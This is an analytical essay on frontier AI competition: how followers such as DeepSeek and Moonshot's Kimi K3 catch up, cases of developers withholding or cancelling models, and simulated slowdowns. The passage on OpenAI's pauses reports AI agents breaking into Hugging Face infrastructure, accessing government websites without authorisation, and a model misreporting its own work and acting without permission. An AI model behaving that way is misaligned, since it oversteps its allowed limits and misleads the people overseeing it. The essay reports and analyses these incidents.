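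In the simple model above, this eventually raises the follower's level by about 3 points, but not its long-run speed. Once the follower has moved closer to the leader, it still has to wait for the leader to improve. This is a smaller downside than in the earlier example, where A's monthly releases made B permanently faster. Distillation alone probably wouldn't do that, but it could happen if the follower used A's models to do its own research faster, which would raise h. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models this way.

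Epoch points out that catching up makes it easier for a follower to leapfrog the leader later, which can also make the largest industry step bigger. Suppose a follower discovers a method worth 12 points. If it was 8 points behind, its next model raises the frontier by 4 points. If it had closed the gap to 2.4 points, as the copying follower eventually does when the leaders slow down, the same discovery raises the frontier by 9.6 points. The new model would be weaker in absolute terms than if the leaders had never slowed, but the public would face a jump more than twice as large. The frequency of such jumps depends on how often followers make these discoveries, and Epoch expects most of them to come from the developers with the most compute.

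## Case histories of surprise entrants and open-weight releases

Several releases looked at first as if a follower had jumped past the leaders. The best known are V3 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in the winter of 2024–25, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 index to compare them with OpenAI's o1-mini, whose release was the largest industry step since the start of 2024. The last column gives the rise in the best score of any open-weight model.

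| Model | Release | Developer's own step | Industry step | Position against the record | Rise in best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 7.6 | 6.6 | New record | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.6 below o1 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 6.6 | 0 | 3.0 below o1 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 6.3 | 0 | 5.2 below Claude Fable 5 | 5.3 |

None of the three Chinese models raised the industry frontier. But R1 and Kimi K3 each raised the best open-weight score by more than 5 points, a larger gain than any industry step in that edition of the index since o1.

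### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. The company hid the models' written reasoning, but rivals could see from the answers that training a model to reason at length worked. The full o1 followed on December 17.

DeepSeek released V3 nine days later. Its score of 133.1 was close to those of other non-reasoning models, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.2) and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3). The surprise was its low training cost. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

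A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its speculative figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the extra training. If the o1 figure is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, DeepSeek used between a twentieth and a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

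R1 came out on January 20, 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers and had it write 16 answers to each. Simple rules scored every answer for correctness and format. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

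If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all are in the right format, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training includes no examples of good reasoning, so the model learns what works by trial and error. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as they came to include checks and alternative approaches. The answers from this version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used a few thousand examples that were easier to read, along with further rounds of training, to produce R1.

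This method doesn't need a rival's written reasoning, so OpenAI's decision to hide it could do little to stop DeepSeek. DeepSeek also had a working model earlier than R1's release date suggests. V3's technical report mentions that DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning by distilling an R1-series model. The follower lag in development was therefore at most three and a half months, and close readers of the report had more than three weeks' notice that a reasoning model was coming.

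*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models for academics, describes R1's reasoning as on par with o1's. On Epoch's broader index, R1 scored 3 points below o1, and their 90% intervals narrowly miss overlapping. But R1 scored 3 points above o1-mini. If OpenAI had released no reasoning models and everyone else's releases had stayed the same, R1 would have beaten the previous record by 4.6 points. That scenario is unlikely, but it shows how much OpenAI's earlier releases reduced the industry-wide step at R1's release.

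### A leap or the expected fall in costs

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. People who thought DeepSeek had made a leap could cite its R1 model, which came close to OpenAI's o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Dario Amodei argued that month that DeepSeek's V3 model was an expected point on a curve of steadily falling costs.

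V3's design supports Amodei's view. Its main efficiency gain comes from dividing the model into many specialised parts and using only a few at a time. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces this approach to a Google translation system from 2020 and to papers from early 2024, including DeepSeek's own. It concludes that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", though it notes that this is easier to see in hindsight.

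In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, who led compute research at the think tank RAND, explained why a country with far less compute can still produce a strong model. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so a shortage limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve before it prevents the company from building one good flagship model. Heim called China's advances predictable and thought that total compute mattered more than whether one model matched another.

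Both sides seem partly right. V3 reached an existing level of capability more cheaply, as expected when training costs are falling. R1 is harder to explain that way, because it used a kind of training that was only a few months old. But if R1 had meant that DeepSeek could keep up indefinitely with a tenth of the compute, its later models should have stayed close to the frontier.

METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as frontier models from late 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was 12.5 points below the record. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind. Heim forecast that China would probably match American models during 2025, but at the end of that year the best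 Chinese model in Epoch's index was still 8.6 points behind.

Even DeepSeek's cost advantage is less clear in use than in training. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models CAISI tested lagged American models on cost, performance and security.

### Imitation after a proof that something works

DeepSeek was one of several developers that released reasoning models after OpenAI did. Epoch's list of early reasoning models includes Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released the day after R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, 2025. So three rivals had released reasoning models within five and a half months of o1-preview. They scored 136.2 (Google), 139.7 (DeepSeek) and 141.8 (Anthropic), all below o1. Google took the lead only on March 31, with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

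If the rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's method in two weeks is true, Anthropic took another five months to release a model that used it. Learning the method is evidently only a small part of a follower's lag.

A smaller first release can also let rivals start copying a new method sooner. The o1-preview model scored 7 points lower than o1, but it showed three months earlier that the approach worked. Releasing a method in small steps therefore gives rivals as much extra time to copy it as it gives society to adapt.

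RoseTTAFold, an academic reconstruction of Google DeepMind's protein system AlphaFold 2, is a clearer example of imitation because the team had so little to copy. DeepMind had disclosed a few design features, such as the use of attention (the mechanism behind Transformers) and a component that handles three-dimensional structure. The team didn't know the detailed architecture, training objective or training tricks. It published RoseTTAFold on July 15, 2021, the same day that DeepMind's full paper appeared.

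The academics trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated that this took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute. In both protein prediction and language models, imitators closed most of the gap with the original systems within four to seven months, but none of the first imitations overtook them.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and made the weights available on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Axios headlined its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Nasdaq fell 1.4% the day after the release, but MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model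 haunting Silicon Valley* described the release as adding to an existing sell-off in technology stocks.

In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

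These wins probably make K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Three of the benchmarks were Moonshot's own, and scaling01 noted that none covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. Some margins were tiny, such as 34.8 against Fable 5's 34.7 on a spreadsheet test. On at least one benchmark, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5 refused under its usage policy, and those answers counted towards Fable 5's score.

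Outside tests gave much more uneven results. The Decoder reported the scores for web page design and hard mathematics and, separately, the index from Artificial Analysis. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rated by people | 1,679 | 1,631 |
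| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Full control of a target program (41 tasks) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack (32 in all) | 17 | 28.5 on average |

K3 raised the frontier in one narrow skill, front-end coding. On the usual Elo scale, its lead there means that people would prefer its work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. It was far behind in mathematics and hacking.

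Using a preliminary Epoch score of 155.5, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and more likely six. Epoch's later score of 157.3 fits the shorter end of this range.

That score is still higher than expected from Moonshot's earlier progress. From Kimi K2 in July 2025 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the company gained 13.5 points a year, a pace that would have taken it to about 154 by K3's release. The surprise was therefore about 3 points, or nearly three months of progress at the frontier's recent speed. Part of it could be measurement error, since the 90% interval for K3's score starts at 154.7.

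If we simulate a leading developer holding back by deleting all its models, K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 without OpenAI's models and GPT-5.5 Pro without Anthropic's. K3 sets a record only when both companies' models are deleted, and then by just 2.7 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro. For R1, deleting OpenAI's models alone was enough to produce a 4.6-point step. This suggests that a surprise entrant now has more strong models to beat than in early 2025, though the test again assumes that the entrant's model would have been just as good without the deleted ones.

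scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models, and named Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 as probably already trained. Models with those names did appear by September. If the companies had finished them by July, some of K3's apparent catching up came from the timing of the leaders' releases.

### A small step in capability can be a large one in availability

A release that doesn't advance the industry frontier can still change who can use a given capability, at what price and under whose control. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people run the weights on their own machines. UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full hacking ability, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting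 the same attacks. So an attacker without special access might gain more from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses to help. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The network had no active defenders, but for many users K3 may have been the first model that could complete such an attack and wouldn't refuse to try. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, which rules out most individuals, although they can pay a company that hosts it.

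The leaders' small steps did give defenders some warning here, because four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack. The UK institute measured the lag for open-weight models on cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, which is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Open-weight steps can be large even when steps at the industry frontier are small. Between January 2025 and July 2026, no record in Epoch's September index beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, but K3's release raised the best open-weight score by 5.3 points. Closed developers can make open-weight steps smaller only by releasing weights themselves, which would make the capability available even sooner.

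One entrant can also influence whether other developers release their model weights. Epoch AI noted that several Chinese companies released open-weight models after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for changing its policy.

### The strongest contrary case

No outsider in these case histories jumped well past the frontier. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, so no Chinese company has done it. The rich American latecomers xAI and Meta haven't either, since Grok 4 and Muse Spark both fell short of the record.

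The closest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record by 6.6 points when OpenAI was in second place. o1-preview, released the same day, beat Claude's record by 5.8 points. A developer in second place can therefore raise the industry record by a large step.

OpenAI had led for most of the previous 18 months and had as much compute as almost anyone, so it was hardly a surprise entrant. Had Anthropic taken smaller steps that summer at the same rate of progress, it would have reduced o1-mini's step only by releasing a model better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet before September 12. Anthropic's next improvement came in October and was worth about 4 points. If an early version had been ready in August, releasing it could have reduced OpenAI's step by at most that amount.

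### How much a few cases can show

People remember entrants that came close to the leaders, so the famous cases make a typical entrant look stronger than it is. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, came out in the same month as V3 but scored 123.9, almost 13 points below the record at the time, and few people treat it as a turning point. This bias probably doesn't hide a public release that far surpassed the leaders, because such a release would be even more famous, but it could easily hide a model that a company or government never released.

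There are also very few cases. V3 and R1 come from the same company and share a base model, so they are hardly independent.

The followers' shortage of compute is a bigger reason for caution about the future. DeepSeek and Moonshot fell short of the frontier while competing against companies with far more chips, and that shortage may not last. Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models probably wouldn't narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making chips in China. It was less sure about the longer run, when Chinese companies may have more domestic, smuggled or rented chips. But leaders that use their best models to speed up their own research could pull further ahead.

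The supply of computing power can change quickly. According to Heim, China gained the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips after the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced chips for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export rules. Chinese developers still need more hardware for the same result. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, with higher energy use and harder engineering.

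The cases provide little evidence about a follower that has both a leader's compute and a method nobody else knows. DeepSeek had an efficient design but little compute, and xAI had plenty of compute but, in Epoch's view, probably used it inefficiently. The nearest example is OpenAI in September 2024, which had both a leader's compute and a method nobody else knew.

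## What happened when a developer held back

Developers have withheld finished models or postponed training several times since 2019. Each case is a rough natural experiment that shows how long it took someone else to release a similar model and how large a step that model was.

Cases in which a developer held back are weak evidence of the effect of holding back, because we can't observe what would have happened in the same months if the developer had gone ahead. Developers also tend to hold back just after something alarming has happened, and the same event may make their rivals more careful. The table gives only the basic facts.

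| What the developer withheld | For how long | What someone else released | Size of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's full GPT-2 (2019) | Nearly nine months | OpenGPT-2, after six months | Twice the size of the largest GPT-2 then public |
| Anthropic's first Claude (2022) | About a year | ChatGPT, later the same year | Too early for Epoch's index |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Partners only from April | Kimi K3 in July, weaker at hacking | 0 overall, 5.3 points among open-weight models |
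| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Cancelled | Claude Fable 5.2 in November | About 5 points |
| Anthropic's next model (2026) | Training delayed by at least six weeks | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

### GPT-2 and its replicas

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI had described the design well enough for others to try building their own version.

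Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a replica of the full GPT-2 model on August 22. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters two days earlier, so the replica was about twice the size of the largest GPT-2 then public. If OpenAI had released only the smallest version, the replica would have been twelve times as large as the public model. Releasing GPT-2 in stages therefore reduced the step, even though withholding the full model kept it from the public for only six months.

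Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own replica that summer but held back, as OpenAI had, after discussing it with people there. His decision did not delay public access, because Gokaslan and Cohen published their replica. When several followers can build the same thing, the one most willing to publish determines when the public gets it.

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. That may mean GPT-2 was never very dangerous, in which case we can learn little from the episode about whether a smaller step prevents harm. Few people can afford to replicate a frontier model today, but the companies that can are much better equipped than two graduates with borrowed computing power.

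### The Claude that nobody outside Anthropic used

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In March 2023, it explained that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

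This episode fits the pessimistic view best. The cautious developer held back, and a rival introduced the public to capable chatbots instead. But ChatGPT was a much bigger step in public attention than in capability. OpenAI had been selling programmers access to closely related models for months before it made one free to use on the web.

If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, ChatGPT would probably have been less of a surprise. But the rush that followed ChatGPT, with Microsoft launching a chatbot within three months, might also have started earlier. Holding back may have delayed that rush by a few months, but it also made the later step larger, so the two aims conflicted.

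Those months may not have been worth much. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are different, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

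### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give its partner organisations time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The wave of vulnerabilities that organisations disclosed in June suggests that they used the time.

Defenders had about three and a half months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was clearly weaker than the best closed models at hacking but would attempt attacks that other models refused. If Mythos had been released to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have gotten it on the same day.

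No rival made a large leap while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same month, raised the public frontier by 3.2 points, and the only other record before September was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which raised it by less than one point. However, Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch's September data. If it was far above Fable 5, part of the step was still to come, when some developer first offered that level to everyone. Restricting a model doesn't make the step smaller, but it can make it safer by giving people time to prepare.

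### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. The first was an accident in July, when its models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. The second was OpenAI's later announcement that it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, as Constantin (2026) reported on August 7 in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

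OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, but smaller runs and evaluations continued.

GPT-6 Astra was out by September and scored 166 on Epoch's index, about 3.5 points above the record Claude Fable 5 had set in June. No industry step in between can have been much larger than that. No company made a leap during OpenAI's summer pause, but the pause lasted only two weeks, which left little time for one.

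OpenAI stopped again in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The following Monday, September 28, it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

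The most detailed account is Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But compared with its predecessor, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pushing ahead without asking permission. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

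This is mixed evidence for small steps. Judging by its name, GPT-6.1 Astra was a modest update, but its predecessor's alignment didn't carry over. However, OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model, and having a recent, similar model for comparison must have made the regression easier to recognise.

What did the cancellation do to the industry's steps? The next record was apparently Claude Fable 5.2's, which took the frontier from 169 to 174 in November. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored. Suppose it would have scored *x*, somewhere between 169 and 174, and that Anthropic would have released the same model anyway. The largest step would then have been

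larger of (x − 169) and (174 − x)

which is smallest when *x* is halfway, at 171.5. So the cancellation made the largest step at most 2.5 points bigger, and it made no difference if the model would have scored 169 or less. That seems a small price for not releasing a model that misled its users.

OpenAI's own next step probably grew too. Zeff reported that the company would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. When a developer skips a release but keeps developing, its customers and safety team have to adjust to two updates at once.

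The releases that followed are weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two days after OpenAI's announcement, so it must have finished most of the work long before. Anthropic may also have been far along with Fable 5.2. These releases fit the simple assumption that B releases what it was going to release anyway, but they cover only a few weeks, which is too short for a company to change its training plans.

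Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He argued that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and so cause little or no overall slowdown. If he is right, OpenAI might not have moved faster by being less careful that autumn, since a release in October could have led to an incident in November and another pause.

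### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

The delay to training and the pause in releases affect the size of steps differently, though press coverage of Amodei's announcement on November 30 sometimes conflated them.

Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January, which pushes back its next generation of models. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by then. Simulations suggest that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only days.

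The pause in general releases affects models that Anthropic has already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Some launches moved back as a result. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at 14 points a year, a three-month pause in releases would leave its public models an extra 3.5 points behind. The public could then get those points all at once, unless rivals had released something similar in the meantime. A pause in releases therefore tends to make the next public step larger, unlike a delay in training.

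Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This addresses the danger that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company that built it, which a pause in public releases does not address.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, is a trial version of a rule that Amodei wants governments to impose. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one, and an authorised regulator could extend the wait. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, Amodei thinks two weeks is still useful because it prevents the tightest loop, in which a developer uses a model to work on its successor as soon as the model's own training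 ends.

How much the wait matters depends on how often a company finishes a new model. If it finishes one every 91 days, a 14-day wait means its researchers use the previous model 15% of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would have the newest model for only one day before its successor was ready, so each model would in effect help build the one after its successor. The 14-day wait is more a test of whether the rule is workable than a way to slow development.

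Under a one-sided rule, if Anthropic released a model during the two weeks, rivals' engineers could use it to speed up their work before Anthropic's own researchers could.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff got less attention than its release delay, but it may set the company back the most. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The six-week delay ends in January, but these people may be away from capabilities research for much longer.

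Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation and would spend the time and computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a misleading public statement of this kind would invite a whistleblower. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's are better placed to find out.

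The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, less than two weeks after their debut. That counts a little against the idea that shareholders make any delay impossible, but one day's trading is weak evidence, particularly because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

It is too early to see how rivals will respond. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described a proposal for AI companies to agree on such limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. That is an offer to slow down together, which is different from matching Anthropic's delay. Any gap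 in Anthropic's releases will also take time to appear, since a model whose pretraining starts in January is unlikely to reach the public before spring.

### Does restraint spread?

Amodei's case for building frontier models depends on other companies copying Anthropic's good practices. In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He calls this a race to the top, and thinks it works less powerfully for a company that isn't in the lead.

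Amodei also admits that leading speeds up the whole field. The position that gives Anthropic its influence over safety practices therefore also gives rivals a stronger model to match. Whether the good outweighs the harm is an empirical question, and neither has been quantified. His evidence is his recollection of conversations with recruits.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. In his view, Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei admitted that a company can raise standards from second place or a tie for first, and Mowshowitz concludes that it therefore doesn't need to be ahead. Even the hiring story worries him a little, because candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

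In at least one case, a developer promised within days to match another's commitment. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 12, Altman had said OpenAI would match this. But giving evaluators access does little to slow a company down. Limits on the rate of progress, by contrast, would need coordination across the industry and in some cases government support, Amodei wrote in the same essay.

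Anthropic also did not always go first. OpenAI paused training in August, before either of Amodei's essays. InfoQ noted that an Anthropic footnote credited OpenAI with assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer. Both companies were reacting to the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei wrote that every frontier company should treat as its own. Because they slowed down after the same incident, it is very hard to tell whether one influenced the other.

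Many of the people who build these models doubt that companies will slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

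Events since then suggest that the pressure is real but that developers can sometimes resist it. OpenAI paused some training within weeks of the letter, and Anthropic delayed a whole generation of models four months after it. But neither stopped for good, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would stop if he believed that nobody could build AI safely. Johnson took him to mean that Anthropic won't stop advancing while competitors pass it, and that the delay should encourage others to call for a larger halt.

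The letter also makes it more plausible that Amodei's hiring argument applies to pacing. If more than a thousand employees want the option to slow down, a company that shows restraint may find it easier to recruit and keep them. But they asked for coordination between companies and countries, not for their own employer to slow down first.

All these statements come from people with something to gain. Executives benefit from looking responsible, and a company that fears it is falling behind benefits if everyone slows down. Some readers were scornful for this reason, and one accused OpenAI, in a comment that InfoQ collected, of asking the whole industry to slow down so that its own models would look less bad. The executives' statements are decent evidence of what they want others to believe about their plans. The cancelled model and the reassigned staff are better evidence of the plans themselves,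 because the companies gave something up.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies' safety frameworks, which are written policies for testing and safeguarding models with dangerous capabilities, show more precisely how far each company has tied its caution to what others do. All three of the largest American developers have included some escape clause.

Anthropic's clause has become broader with each major revision. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider weaker safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it weakened them, it would have to acknowledge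 the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. It kept a commitment to delay development if it was ahead of other developers and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In November 2026, OpenAI published another framework, which covers a model's whole life cycle.

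Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some protections do society little good unless every developer has them.

The reasoning behind these clauses resembles the arithmetic of industry steps. Once a rival has released a model at 160, withholding a second one at that level protects nobody from the capability. But when every company reasons this way, safeguards can fall almost to the level of the least careful one. If three developers' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, a rule like OpenAI's could let the first two drop to just above 3.

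A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. In the game models, a leader's pause works partly because the leader will resume racing if its rival doesn't pause too, so the rival can't count on overtaking it easily. Such a promise can be a credible warning or a convenient excuse, depending on whether outsiders can check what both companies are doing.

A model that deceives its own users does harm wherever people use it, and what rivals sell hardly changes that. By contrast, one more model that helps people write malware may add little harm if another company already sells one. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the same day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would apply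 the test during training, well before rivals' releases become relevant.

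## Simulations of a slowdown by one developer or one country

Simulations show the same months with and without a restriction, a comparison the case histories lack. The estimates for Anthropic's November measures come from the AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project.

### How a policy becomes a delay

The model follows a leading AI company. It measures the capability of the company's best AI by its effective compute, meaning the computing power the company would need to match that AI with present-day training methods:

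effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Researchers raise software efficiency by running experiments:

growth rate of software efficiency = (research taste × experiment throughput) / difficulty

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on the compute available to run experiments and the human or AI labour available to code them. A company with unlimited programmers would still be limited by its compute. The difficulty of finding further improvements rises as software improves, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

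AI feeds back into this equation by writing more of the code and, later, by improving research taste. If taste improves enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this a taste-only singularity. Some of its simulations go from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within months, and in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute.

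The simulated company passes several milestones. An automated coder can replace all the company's programmers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes the company's human researchers obsolete too. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work, and a superintelligence is much better than those experts.

To estimate a policy's effect, forecasters run the simulation with and without it, compare when a milestone is reached, and repeat this for many sets of assumptions. A cap on research compute directly reduces how fast a company can run experiments, while a waiting period doesn't change its compute but makes it do research with an older AI.

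### Who has to comply

Lifland published the first three estimates in the table in December 2026. The last is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026).

| Measure | Who would follow it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Anthropic alone | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Anthropic alone | About 2 weeks for SAR, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
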